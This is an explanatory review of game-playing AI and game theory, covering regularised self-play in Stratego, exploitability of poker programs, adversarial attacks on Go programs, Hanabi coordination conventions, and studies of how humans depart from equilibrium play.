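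Over two months of ranked play, the agent won 946 of 1,147 games, or 82.5 per cent. Against the strongest group, people rated at least 100, it won 69.6 per cent. Straka and colleagues also recalculated every player's rating from more than 170,000 ranked games, using two rating systems with three settings each, and the agent came first every time. Under one setting, though, there was a 25 per cent chance that some other player was at least as strong.

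They tested several parts of the training recipe separately:

- **Averaging parameters.** The averaged network was weaker than the latest one for the first few thousand iterations, because it still included very early parameters. Its lead later shrank too, to 32 Elo points after 39,000 iterations.
- **Discarding uninformative decisions.** The agent trained only on the quarter of decisions with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative. After 24 hours, runs that discarded decisions in this way were 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of runs that kept everything.
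- **Extra rewards.** Rewarding progress during the game, and not only the final result, gave a lead of about 150 points after 24 hours. The lead fell to 90 points after 48 hours.
- **Schedules.** Three ways of reducing the update size and the entropy bonus gave similar results, though each had only one run.

Some of these findings differ from those for Ataraxos. Discarding uninformative decisions saved time in both Generals.io and Stratego, but it helped the agent learn more from each game only in Stratego. Ataraxos's developers found the gradual reduction in update size crucial, while Straka and colleagues suspect that the starting and final values matter more than the path between them. Neither team's settings are likely to suit every game.

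Regularisation stabilises learning from wins and losses, but the agent first has to win some games. An untrained agent almost never captures a distant enemy base, so the entropy bonus was not enough to get training started. Straka and colleagues therefore began with the two bases only 2 to 6 steps apart and gradually moved them apart to the normal distance of at least 17.

### Where a penalty falls short

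A uniform reference policy pulls a player toward every action, including bad ones. Suppose the player has two good actions and 98 bad ones that each earn one point less. At temperature 0.5, a logit response puts 87 per cent of its probability on the bad actions. At temperature 0.1 that falls to 0.2 per cent, but the penalty may then be too weak to keep the player mixing between the good actions.

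Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, replace the even reference with a running average of the agent's own parameters. After each update, the average moves a small fraction τ of the way toward the latest network:

θ_average ← (1 − τ)θ_average + τθ

A KL penalty then pulls the agent toward the averaged network's policy. Once the agent stops choosing a bad action, that action's probability under the averaged policy gradually falls. If the agent has been switching between good actions, the averaged policy still gives each of them some probability. This provides part of the benefit of a population with only one extra network. Straka and colleagues used a similar average when their agent played matches, but not during training.

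Maidment and colleagues tested this idea on rock-paper-scissors with uneven payoffs. In the ordinary game, their method did about as well as using a uniform reference policy. They then made players steer across a small grid to select each move, with a heavy loss for failing to arrive in time, so that nearly all sequences of actions were bad. Their agent reached low exploitability within 2 million steps, while an agent with a uniform reference and a steadily fading penalty made no progress for about 7 million. The averaged policy was usually less exploitable than the latest one, and the method also did better in similar versions of Kuhn poker and Goofspiel. The strategic part of each of these games is small, so the results don't show how the method would do in Stratego.

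Noise from constant randomising is a separate problem. Fan and Farina reduce it with a second network that sees all the hidden cards during training and estimates the value of every action. Their method replaces the value of the action a player chose with an average over the values of all the actions the player might have chosen. This adds about 5 per cent to the computation. In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game for three players, their agent overtook the previous best program after about 40 per cent as much training.

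A single penalised learner has clearly overtaken older methods in Stratego, but not in poker. In two-player no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount up to all their chips, Fan and Farina's agent beat Slumbot, a strong program, by 3.3 big blinds per hundred hands without using search. The uncertainty was still 1.9 big blinds after a million hands, and they don't consider the win decisive. They also note that their method has no general proof of convergence when neural networks represent the policies, and neither does PPO.

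Exploration limits what self-play can learn when only a long, precise series of actions leads to an interesting decision. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) added steering tasks of 10 or 20 steps to each decision in Kuhn poker and Goofspiel. With 20 steps, ordinary regularised self-play learned essentially nothing in Goofspiel, where its exploitability stayed at about 6. When training games began at positions from recorded games, exploitability fell steadily. The recordings came from a script that steered correctly but chose cards at random, so the method doesn't need examples of good strategy. Lanier and colleagues hope to use human games in the same way but have not tested this.

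Starting training in the middle of a game can teach the wrong strategy when information is hidden. Suppose a Kuhn poker program always started with the second player holding the Queen and facing a bet, and the bettor was equally likely to hold the Jack or the King. Half of the bets would be bluffs, whatever the first player had learned to do, so the second player would learn to call every time. In a real game, an opponent could exploit this by betting only with the King.

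Lanier and colleagues saw little sign of this problem in their versions of Kuhn poker and Goofspiel. In a game they designed to provoke it, exploitability stayed above 0.7 when they trained only from recorded positions. They removed most of the error by starting half of the games normally and giving the network an input that marked which kind of start each game had.

### When a population still earns its cost

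A single learner with a carefully tuned regularisation penalty is now the sensible first choice for a two-player zero-sum game in which an agent can find the good actions by chance early in training. It needs less compute than a population, and it did better than the original population methods in Rudolph and colleagues' tests. How it compares with the best recent population methods is still unclear from those tests.

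A population makes more sense when good strategies are hard to find and easy to abandon. AlphaStar's agents were already penalised for moving away from human play, and adding exploiters still made the main agents much stronger. This is probably the best evidence that a population can improve on regularisation alone. It doesn't show how strong a single agent could have become if it had also used the exploiters' hardware, and AlphaStar's penalty kept pulling agents toward human play, while the one for Ataraxos faded.

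The stored policies can also be useful after training. Exploiters can test a finished agent, although developers can also train exploiters to test an agent built without a population. An agent meant to profit from other players' mistakes needs to train against opponents who make them. Self-play with a penalty stops supplying such opponents as the agent improves, so developers have to add weak or human-like ones.

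## Why a trained strategy may still be exploitable

In games as large as Stratego, developers judge a finished strategy by its results against the opponents they have. A strategy can do very well against those opponents and still have a serious weakness. Some weaknesses come from what training left out, and others arise because an equilibrium offers much less protection outside two-player zero-sum games.

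### Equilibria of a smaller game

The solution of a meta-game is safe only against the strategies in the population. For instance, if the population contains only rock and paper, PSRO always plays paper, which loses every game to scissors.

Poker programs have had the same problem on a much larger scale. Two-player no-limit hold'em can have more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so for years developers solved a simplified version. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) describes the usual method. Developers group similar hands, allow only a few bet sizes, and find an approximate equilibrium of the simplified game. During play, the program treats each hand and bet as the most similar one in that game.

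Suppose a program has learned to respond only to bets of 50 and 100 chips when the pot is 100. It calls a bet of 100 half the time, so a bluff of that size breaks even, winning 100 or losing 100 equally often. If an opponent bluffs with 80 chips instead, the program rounds this up to 100 and still calls half the time. The bluff now wins 100 or loses 80, for an average profit of 10 chips. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (Sonawane and Chheda, 2024) reports that the developers of an early program called Tartanian first tried rounding, found that opponents could exploit it, and switched to a randomised rule.

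Lisý and Bowling measured how much a program could lose if it distinguished every hand but used only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all-in. An opponent limited to the same bets could win at most 9 big blinds per hundred hands. An opponent with 56 bet sizes won about 240, more than three times the 75 that a player loses by folding every hand. Randomising how the program rounded the opponent's bets to sizes it could handle lowered the loss only to about 198.

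Grouping hands also makes a strategy much more exploitable. Lisý and Bowling attacked four programs from an annual computer poker competition, using only bet sizes that the programs' simplified games almost certainly included. The programs still lost between 260 and 404 big blinds per hundred hands. Such programs were usually close to equilibrium in their own simplified games, so more training on those games would not have helped much.

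### Situations that training rarely reaches

Even when a program trains on the full game, it may learn little about information sets that self-play rarely reaches. In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, the first player checks every hand. If self-play settles on this equilibrium, the second player never faces a bet, and training gives no feedback on how often to call with the Queen. Suppose the network ends up folding every Queen to a bet. In self-play, the first player still loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, as at equilibrium. But a new opponent who bets every Jack, and otherwise plays as the first player did in self-play, wins an average of 1/9 of a chip per hand.

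In a longer game, training can leave much of the tree unvisited. If reaching an information set takes five moves that the policy makes 1 per cent of the time each, it comes up about once in 10 billion games. An attacker who controls those five moves can make them in every game. An entropy bonus makes such visits less rare, but no training run covers every information set of a game like Stratego. Rudolph and colleagues point out that small test games can hide this problem, because an agent returns to the same few information sets repeatedly, whereas in large games it has to play well in vast numbers of situations it has never seen.

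*Approximate exploitability*, the 2020 paper that treats a fixed opponent as part of the environment, may contain an example from Go. The researchers trained a strong Go program by self-play, then trained an attacker against it. The attacker won by steering the game to a final position that the program scored wrongly. Until the end, the program's network predicted a win. The researchers' best guess is that the program had met such boards only at the very start of its training and had since forgotten that they led to a loss.

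### Games with three or more players

In a two-player zero-sum game, if the players take their strategies from different equilibria, the resulting pair is still an equilibrium. This is not guaranteed with three players.

Facebook AI (2019) illustrates this with the Lemonade Stand game, in which each player secretly picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Three players are in equilibrium whenever they are evenly spaced, and there are infinitely many ways to do this. Think of the ring as a clock face, and suppose each player has computed a different equilibrium:

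| Player | Equilibrium this player has in mind (Ann, Ben, Cal) | Point this player picks |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12, 4, 8 | 12 |
| Ben | 9, 1, 5 | 1 |
| Cal | 3, 7, 11 | 11 |

All three end up within two hours of one another. Ann is one hour from each neighbour instead of four and would do much better at 6 o'clock, so the result is not an equilibrium, even though each player computed their own strategy correctly.

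Even if everyone starts from the same equilibrium, a player who sticks to it can lose when two others change. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone who is alone in their choice gives one point to each of the others. If all three choose at random, each averages zero and nobody can gain by changing alone. If two of them switch to always choosing heads, the third, still choosing at random, is alone half the time and loses one point per game on average. The two who switched only need to settle on the same side, which they can do without a secret agreement.

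Facebook AI and Carnegie Mellon University built Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em, to beat strong human players over many hands, which it did. Its developers did not try to reach an equilibrium, and their self-play algorithm is not guaranteed to find one with six players. They note that poker gives players little opportunity to communicate or collude, so success there may not carry over to games in which several opponents can work together.

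### Conventions that outsiders don't share

In a fully cooperative game, no opponent profits from an agent's weakness, so exploitability in the usual sense doesn't apply. The corresponding risk is that an agent does well only with partners it trained with. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) defines a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. In the cooking game Overcooked, for instance, an agent may learn to expect its partner to bring onions from the right. If a human brings them from the left, the agent faces a situation it never met in training.

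In an example from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, since that scores highest with a partner who has learned the same choice. Two agents from separate training runs will then match about one time in nine, averaging 0.11 points. Both would do better to choose the 0.9-point lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

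The card game Hanabi has many such choices. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and give a limited number of hints about colour or rank so that the team can play cards in the right order. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents by the same self-play method, with different random seeds and network designs. Each agent averaged 23.97 points out of a possible 25 when it played with itself. Their cross-play score, the average when agents from separate runs play together, was only 2.52. In one pairing, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

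Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, randomly relabels the colours for each partner during training, so that a convention can't depend on a particular colour. This raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Adding a task in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a strong self-play agent, averaging 9.15.

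The self-play agent in that test had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seeds, so good cross-play doesn't ensure that an agent will work well with people. Newer results show this more strongly. The table shows two-player Hanabi scores from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026). The last column uses bots trained on records of human games as stand-ins for human partners.

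| Training method | With itself | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 |
| Self-play with a large entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 |
| Self-play guided by human conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 |

The large entropy bonus almost eliminates the gap between separate runs, but the agents do no better with the human-like bots. The agents all seem to reach the same conventions, and people use different ones. Off-belief learning makes an agent interpret its partner's past moves as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them, which leaves less room for private codes. For the last method, a language model wrote a program that follows a published set of human conventions. A network then trained by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the program's moves.

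Larger teams make the problem worse. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents in three-player Hanabi scored 23.98 with themselves, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 in teams that included a bot trained to imitate people. Mixed-motive games such as Diplomacy, in which players compete but also need allies, involve both the problem of conventions and the problem of multiple opponents.

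### Estimating exploitability by attack

When a game is too large for exact calculation, researchers can estimate a strategy's exploitability by attacking it. In poker, Lisý and Bowling introduced a cheap attack called local best response. It requires access to the target program's action probabilities, but not to its cards. The attacker works as follows:

1. Begin by treating every hand the target could hold as equally likely.
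2. After each action by the target, multiply each hand's probability by the chance that the target would take that action with that hand, then rescale the results to add up to 1.
3. Estimate the value of each possible action, assuming that the target may fold immediately but that otherwise both players check or call to the end.
4. Take the action with the highest value, or fold if none is above zero.

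If the pot is *P*, the attacker has to pay *c* to call, and a raise adds *b* more, the estimated value of raising is

*fP* + (1 − *f*)[*w*(*P* + *b*) − (1 − *w*)(*c* + *b*)]

where *f* is the chance that the target folds and *w* is the attacker's chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot is 10 chips, there is nothing to call, and the attacker is considering a bet of 10. If the target folds half the time and the attacker wins 30 per cent of the remaining hands, the bet is worth 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 4.5 chips. Checking with a 40 per cent chance of winning at showdown is worth only 4, so the attacker bets.

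The attacker plays legal poker, so on average it can't win more than a true best response would. Its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error, and the bound can be very loose. A player who always calls loses about 5,000 big blinds per hundred hands to a best response, which waits until all the cards are dealt and then goes all-in with the better half of its hands. Local best response won about 3,400 from this player because it went all-in as soon as it became the favourite. It won about 4,900 when Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the last two betting rounds, and nothing when they limited it to calling and folding.

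An attack can also lose to an exploitable target, so a failed attack shows only that this attacker did not find a weakness. When Lisý and Bowling limited the attacker to the same two bet sizes as the program that distinguished every hand, the attacker lost 54 big blinds per hundred hands, although a true best response with those bets would have won 9.

Outside poker, researchers usually freeze the target strategy and use reinforcement learning to train an attacker to beat it. *Approximate exploitability* combines reinforcement learning with search. In Leduc poker, where exact figures are available, the learned attacker won 93 per cent of what a best response would win against a weak trained agent, and 86 per cent against a player who chose actions at random.

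In chess, the method worked only against an early version of the target. The researchers think it failed against later versions because the attacker never won a game and so had no wins to learn from. The results don't show whether those versions have no weakness or have one that is hard to find by chance.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The best-known attacks of this kind are on Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. It learned to win more than 97 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that searched enough to be superhuman, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

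The attacker beat KataGo by luring it into a blunder that a human would avoid, yet it lost to amateurs, who play far worse than KataGo. The spinning-top picture of games suggests that such cycles become rare near the highest level of skill, but this one includes a superhuman program.

KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to its training, and the program learned to defend against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

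- **Training on attack positions.** New attackers beat the improved versions of KataGo too, mostly with variations on the same trick. One of them used a different trick.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the program beat nearly every earlier attacker. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the program's computing power, won 81 per cent of games at a moderate search setting. It won only 4 per cent when the program searched eight times as much, but another attacker still won 42 per cent at a far higher setting.
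- **A different kind of neural network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a transformer, in case the original network design was at fault. A retrained attacker won 78 per cent of games against it.

These defences did increase the compute needed for an attack, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. They suggest that PSRO or the method behind DeepNash might find such attacks and train the system to resist them, but they did not test either.

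The attacks on Go programs show that self-play can produce a program that is far stronger than any human but still loses to a simple strategy missing from its training. Go has no hidden information, so the attacks aren't evidence that poker or Stratego programs bluff at the wrong rates. But hidden information gives an attacker more to exploit, since a program can also make mistakes in how often it chooses each action.

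### What a winning record measures

A winning record depends on the opponents. Suppose people throw rock 40 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors 30 per cent each. A program that always plays paper wins 40 per cent of its games against them and loses 30 per cent, but it has the highest possible exploitability because an opponent who always plays scissors would beat it every time.

Matches between programs can mislead in the same way. In *Approximate exploitability*, a nearly perfect Leduc poker strategy won only 30 per cent of what a best response would have won against the weak trained agent, so the match result greatly understated how exploitable that agent was. Among the competition programs that Lisý and Bowling attacked, Act1 lost the least to their attacks, but it had lost to Slumbot in the competition.

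Some human opponents have had a real chance to look for weaknesses. Facebook AI notes that in other games, programs sometimes did well at first and then lost once people discovered their flaws. It therefore had professionals play 10,000 hands against Pluribus over 12 days, for a share of $50,000. Pluribus did not adapt to them, and it won about 5 big blinds per hundred hands after a correction for luck. Pim Niemeijer played 20 games against Ataraxos knowing that it would not adapt during them either. The three-time world champion Vincent de Boer considered this a large handicap, according to AtaraxosAI.

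These matches are much better evidence than a few games against unprepared opponents. They make it unlikely that either program had a flaw that an expert could find and exploit within a few weeks. But the players' search for flaws was small compared with a trained attack. A different group of five professionals faced Pluribus each day, so it may be that no one played all 10,000 hands. The players also couldn't check how the program would play other cards, as local best response does, or practise against a private copy for millions of games.

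People can also exploit weaknesses they would have struggled to find on their own. Wang and colleagues report that human experts learned the attack on KataGo and used it to consistently beat several superhuman Go programs without help from a computer.

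## How human action frequencies depart from equilibrium

Researchers can compare human play with equilibrium most exactly in games small enough to solve by hand. In *Blind Stealing*, Van Essen and Wooders (2013) designed a two-player poker game for this purpose. The deck has one ace and three kings. The small blind antes one chip, the big blind antes two, and each draws a card. The small blind then folds or bets three more chips. After a bet, the big blind folds or pays two chips to call. An ace wins the pot, and two kings split it.

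Almost everyone bet or called with the ace, so the interesting decisions involve kings. A big blind who calls with a king loses two chips to an ace and gains two by splitting the pot with another king, so calling breaks even if half the small blind's bets are made with the ace. When the big blind has a king, the small blind is twice as likely to hold a king as the ace, so at equilibrium the small blind bets a king half the time. The big blind calls with a king three quarters of the time, which makes betting a king as good as folding it for the small blind.

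Van Essen and Wooders recruited 34 students with an average of more than four years' poker experience and 42 students with none. Each played up to 200 hands against one opponent from the same group, alternating seats. One player in each pair then won $50, and each player's chance of winning it was proportional to their chips, so nobody had a reason to avoid risk. The table shows how often the players bet or called with a king, with the number of decisions in brackets.

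| | Bet with a king | Called with a king |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 75% |
| Poker players, hands 1–100 | 65.5% (1,272) | 73.3% (1,004) |
| Poker players, hands 101–200 | 65.7% (1,307) | 75.3% (959) |
| Students, hands 1–100 | 72.5% (1,609) | 79.9% (1,239) |
| Students, hands 101–200 | 65.3% (1,578) | 77.0% (1,197) |

Both groups bluffed too much, and neither group's betting rate fell below 65 per cent. The poker players began closer to equilibrium, but the students caught up within 100 hands.

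Players lose little by bluffing too often in this game. A small blind who bets 66 per cent of kings loses at most 0.04 chips per hand compared with equilibrium, even against an opponent who always calls. A player who always used the poker players' overall frequencies would be exploitable for about 0.021 chips per hand, and one who used the students' frequencies for about 0.032. Players may have kept bluffing too much because they had little chance of noticing such a small loss in 200 hands.

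### Averages hide individuals

As a group, the poker players called at almost exactly the equilibrium rate of 75 per cent, but many individuals did not. In the first 100 hands, 13 of the 34 differed significantly from that rate, when chance alone would produce about two such cases. Six called too rarely and seven too often, so their errors largely cancelled out in the group average. The students varied more. Three bet every king and four called with every king, while only one poker player stuck to a single action in either seat.

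Overall frequencies also don't show patterns in the order of choices. In 2014 Zhijian Wang, Bin Xu and Hai-Jun Zhou reported that people playing repeated rock-paper-scissors chose each throw about a third of the time, but that their next throw depended on the result of the last one. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* reports that people who win a round are slightly more likely to repeat the winning throw.

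Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player repeats a winning throw 40 per cent of the time and switches to each of the others 30 per cent of the time. An opponent who has just lost to rock should play paper, which wins 40 per cent of the time and loses 30 per cent, for an average gain of 0.1 points. The player's overall frequencies could still be one third each, so an opponent who only counted throws would find nothing to exploit.

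A common test for such patterns counts runs, which are unbroken strings of the same action. Too many or too few runs suggest that a player switches too often or too rarely to be choosing at random. In the blind-stealing game, the test flagged about one player in ten in each seat, among both poker players and students. It flagged 15 of the 50 players in a 1987 experiment by Barry O'Neill, in which paired players each repeatedly chose one of four cards. Van Essen and Wooders suspect that alternating seats made choices in the blind-stealing game less predictable.

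### Serves and penalty kicks

Laboratory subjects usually have little practice at the game and little money at stake, so economists have also studied professional athletes. A tennis server must vary the direction of serves so the receiver can't predict it. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) analyzes 3,026 first serves from ten matches between top professionals, eight of them finals. The equilibrium frequencies are unknown because nobody knows the exact chance of winning a point for each combination of serve and guess. But the theory still predicts that a server will win the same share of points when serving to the receiver's left as to the right.

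In Walker and Wooders's tennis data, servers won 64 per cent of points when they served to the receiver's left and 65 per cent when they served to the right. Walker and Wooders also split the data by server and by the half of the court the serve came from, which gave 40 comparisons. The two win rates differed significantly in only one comparison, fewer than the roughly two expected by chance. In O'Neill's card game, the same test showed significant differences for 10 of 50 players.

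This result is stronger evidence about receivers than about servers. If the receiver guesses left and right with the equilibrium probabilities, both serves win equally often, whatever mix the server uses. Equal win rates therefore don't show that the servers chose the equilibrium frequencies. The test could also miss moderate errors by receivers. In a typical example, receivers should guess left two thirds of the time. If they guessed left only half the time, the test would detect the error in 58 per cent of such datasets. The servers did depart from the theory by switching sides too often for their choices to be random.

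Penalty kicks allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can see which way both the kicker and the goalkeeper went. *Professionals Play Minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) studied 1,417 kicks from professional football. When both players chose the same side, the kicker scored 58 per cent of the time on his weaker side and 70 per cent on his stronger side. When they chose different sides, he scored over 90 per cent of the time. Given these rates, in equilibrium the kicker would choose his weaker side 38.5 per cent of the time and the goalkeeper would choose that side 42.0 per cent of the time. The actual figures were 40.0 and 42.3 per cent.

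Palacios-Huerta also found that individual players scored or saved about equally often with each choice, and that their choices didn't depend on earlier ones. In 2002, Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose had found equal scoring rates in a smaller sample of French and Italian penalties. A professional may take only a few penalties a season and so has little opportunity to fall into a visible pattern, while opponents have weeks to study past kicks. Avoiding patterns is harder for someone playing hundreds of quick poker hands.

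### Whether the skill carries over

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia docet*, had professional footballers play a laboratory game with the same structure as a penalty kick. The professionals played very close to equilibrium, both in this game and in O'Neill's card game. In the card game's equilibrium, a player chooses one card 40 per cent of the time and the other three 20 per cent each. The professionals' frequencies were 39.8, 20.0, 19.8 and 20.4 per cent.

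Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, could not reproduce this result. They used O'Neill's game and a simpler one, Hide and Seek, whose equilibrium is for both players to choose a red card two thirds of the time and a black card one third. Each person made 150 choices. At the 2006 World Series of Poker, 44 poker players played Hide and Seek for $1 a round. They chose red 56 per cent of the time, further from equilibrium than the 61 per cent of 22 students who played for 25 cents a round. More than half of the people in each group chose at frequencies significantly different from equilibrium.

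Average frequencies in O'Neill's game were within a few percentage points of the prediction, but 32 participants from American professional football clubs were further from it than the students or poker players. Levitt and colleagues asked 12 footballers whether the game reminded them of any other game, and none mentioned penalty kicks. Their study differed from the study of Spanish players in several ways that might matter. The American players competed against teammates in their own locker rooms and played 75 rounds in each role, while the Spanish players played 200 rounds in a single role.

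Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, questioned the Spanish data because the professionals' frequencies were too close to the prediction to have come from independent random choices. Someone who chooses an action with 36 per cent probability in each of 200 rounds will miss that figure by more than five percentage points about one time in seven. Levitt and colleagues note that none of the professionals missed by that much in the penalty game. Wooders also found that players who used an action more in the first half of the experiment tended to use it less in the second, as if they were correcting their totals, a habit that an opponent could exploit.

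Experience was more likely to help in the later blind-stealing experiment, because the game used poker terms and resembled a situation its experts knew well. Their head start suggests that some skill carries over when the setting is familiar, but habits carry over too. Van Essen and Wooders obtained records of online play from 16 of the poker players, and those who put money into more pots online also bluffed more in the experiment. In a regression, each extra percentage point of hands played online was associated with about one extra percentage point of bluffing. Since the experimental game had the same equilibrium for everyone, a personal style could only move a player's frequencies further from it.

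Levitt and colleagues also tested whether poker players could exploit a computer that chose evenly among its options. In Hide and Seek, the best response would have won 75 per cent of rounds, but 13 players averaged only 50.9 per cent. In O'Neill's game they came closer to the maximum, winning 57.5 per cent of rounds when 62.5 per cent was possible. If experts are this slow to exploit a fixed and simple flaw, they could easily fail to exploit an opponent's excess bluffing for hundreds of hands.

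### The own-payoff effect

As in Kuhn poker, each player's equilibrium frequencies depend on the other player's payoffs. Suppose the small blind in the blind-stealing game enjoys betting, and the pleasure is worth a fraction of a chip. As Van Essen and Wooders point out, the equilibrium betting rate stays at 50 per cent because the big blind's payoffs haven't changed, while the calling rate rises to cancel out the pleasure of betting.

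People shift toward an action when its payoff rises. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published an example in 2001, using a matching pennies game that students played only once. Row chose top or bottom, and Column chose left or right. Row earned 80 cents for top-left or bottom-right and 40 cents otherwise, while Column earned the reverse. In two other versions, Goeree and Holt changed only Row's payoff for top-left.

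| Row's payoff for top-left | Row plays top: equilibrium | Row plays top: observed | Column plays left: equilibrium | Column plays left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The students playing Column anticipated the change well and came fairly close to equilibrium, while those playing Row favored the action that could earn them more. Because of this own-payoff effect, human frequencies can appear to match equilibrium perfectly in a symmetrical game but be far from it in a slightly different one.

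Quantal response equilibrium predicts the direction of the effect, because players in that model choose an action more often when it pays more. The logit version underestimates the size of the effect if both players share one temperature and value money in proportion to the amount. Under those assumptions, Row plays top at most about 85 per cent of the time in the 320-cent game and at least about 35 per cent in the 44-cent game, but the observed frequencies were 96 and 8 per cent.

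Level-k models instead assume that people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. In the 320-cent game, level-1 and level-2 Rows both play top. A level-1 Column has no preference between left and right, while a level-2 Column expects top and plays right. If a third of the students were at level 1 and the rest at level 2, Row would always play top and Column would play left about 17 per cent of the time, close to what happened. The proportions are chosen to fit the data, though, which gives the model a good deal of freedom.

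The two models also fit the blind-stealing game poorly, in different ways. Quantal response can explain why people bet more than half of their kings, but Van Essen and Wooders show that it allows a betting rate of at most about 60 per cent, and only when the calling rate is below 75 per cent. Most pairs had higher rates than these. When Van Essen and Wooders fitted the model to each pair, the estimates implied smaller decision errors for poker players than for students, although the difference was only marginally significant.

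A level-k model can match the average frequencies but not how individuals played. A level-1 player in this game bets and calls with every king, a level-2 player calls with every king but never bets one, and a level-3 player does neither. If about 66 per cent of people were at level 1, 9 per cent at level 2 and 25 per cent at level 3, the group would bet 66 per cent of its kings and call with 75 per cent. But each person would then always do the same thing with a king in a given seat, and hardly any of the players did. Level-k thinking is also more plausible for a single unfamiliar decision than for a player's 200th hand.

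Van Essen and Wooders considered another explanation, that people especially dislike calling a bet and then seeing an ace. A big blind with this dislike would call less often at a given rate of bluffing, so the small blind would have to bluff more to restore equilibrium. To produce a betting rate of 65 per cent, each such call would have to hurt as much as losing another 0.6 chips, or about 15 cents, which they consider implausibly high. No single model explains both the level of bluffing and the differences between players.

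### Records of online poker

Online poker provides far more decisions than any experiment, and players risk their own money. In an unpublished study of two-player limit hold'em, which Levitt and colleagues describe, Daniel Hirschberg, Levitt and John List found that players who mixed between two actions earned about the same from each. As with tennis serves, equilibrium predicts equal payoffs, but equal payoffs don't establish that the players' own frequencies matched equilibrium.

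The largest dataset covers results but does not break down betting frequencies. In *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) analysed a year of no-limit hold'em from 2009 and 2010, with 76.9 million hands and more than 600,000 player accounts at tables with big blinds of $0.25, $2 and $10. They ranked regular players by their winnings in the first six months and followed them for the next six. In that second period, the top tenth won an average of 5.1 big blinds per hundred hands and the bottom tenth lost 5.9, weighted by hands played and before the site's fees.

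Differences in skill therefore last, and they must come from differences in how people play. Potter van Loon and colleagues cite Kyle Siler's earlier study of online records, which found that playing style was related to results and that players differed less at higher stakes. Their own results show less sign of convergence. The later gap in win rate between the top and bottom tenths of players was 8.1 big blinds per hundred hands at the lowest stakes, 9.0 at the middle stakes and 7.7 at the highest.

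Players' frequencies can also change with their recent results. In *More skill, less bias?*, Lambrecht (2023) looked for the house money effect (taking more risks after winning) and chasing (taking more risks after losing) in online poker. People who showed the house money effect were less skilled and earned less than unbiased players. Chasers earned more and played more often, so players whose risk-taking changes with recent results aren't always weak.

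*Human Behavior vs Game Theory Optimal* (Hirose, 2025) compared how often online poker players bet with how often a solver does. A solver is a program that calculates approximate equilibrium strategies. The study used more than 8,000 hands from Hirose's own games and focused on bets after the first three or four shared cards. Players generally bet more often than the solver, as they did in the blind-stealing experiment, but their rates rose and fell in the same situations as the solver's. After the fourth card, the excess was smaller when the pot was large. Because all the hands come from one person's games, the results may reflect his opponents and choice of tables as much as poker players in general. Betting more than the solver may also be profitable against people who fold too much.

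### Whether solvers have changed human play

Professionals now study solvers heavily. Scientific American reports that they memorise the recommended frequencies for common situations and look for general lessons in rare ones. Liv Boeree, a former professional, said that anyone who tried to play for high stakes without this study would "get eaten alive". Solvers also successfully open the betting in a new round after only calling in the previous one, which players had long regarded as an amateur's mistake.

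Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI* quotes the professional Jason Les as saying that poker had become much tougher in the previous 20 months. Les credited solvers and similar tools, and said that players had begun betting more aggressively to gain small advantages. These accounts make it very likely that human action frequencies changed, at least among serious players. But they come from a few experts and don't show how large the change was or whether it reached ordinary players.

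Studying with a solver doesn't necessarily bring a player's frequencies closer to equilibrium in every game. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) points out that a solver gives an exact betting frequency without explaining it. A player who has memorised one situation may therefore not know how to adjust in another. Players also depart from solver recommendations on purpose. Igor Kurganov, another former professional, told Scientific American that he adjusts more against players he considers weaker, although each adjustment makes him exploitable. A gap between a professional's frequencies and a solver's could therefore be a deliberate response to a particular opponent.

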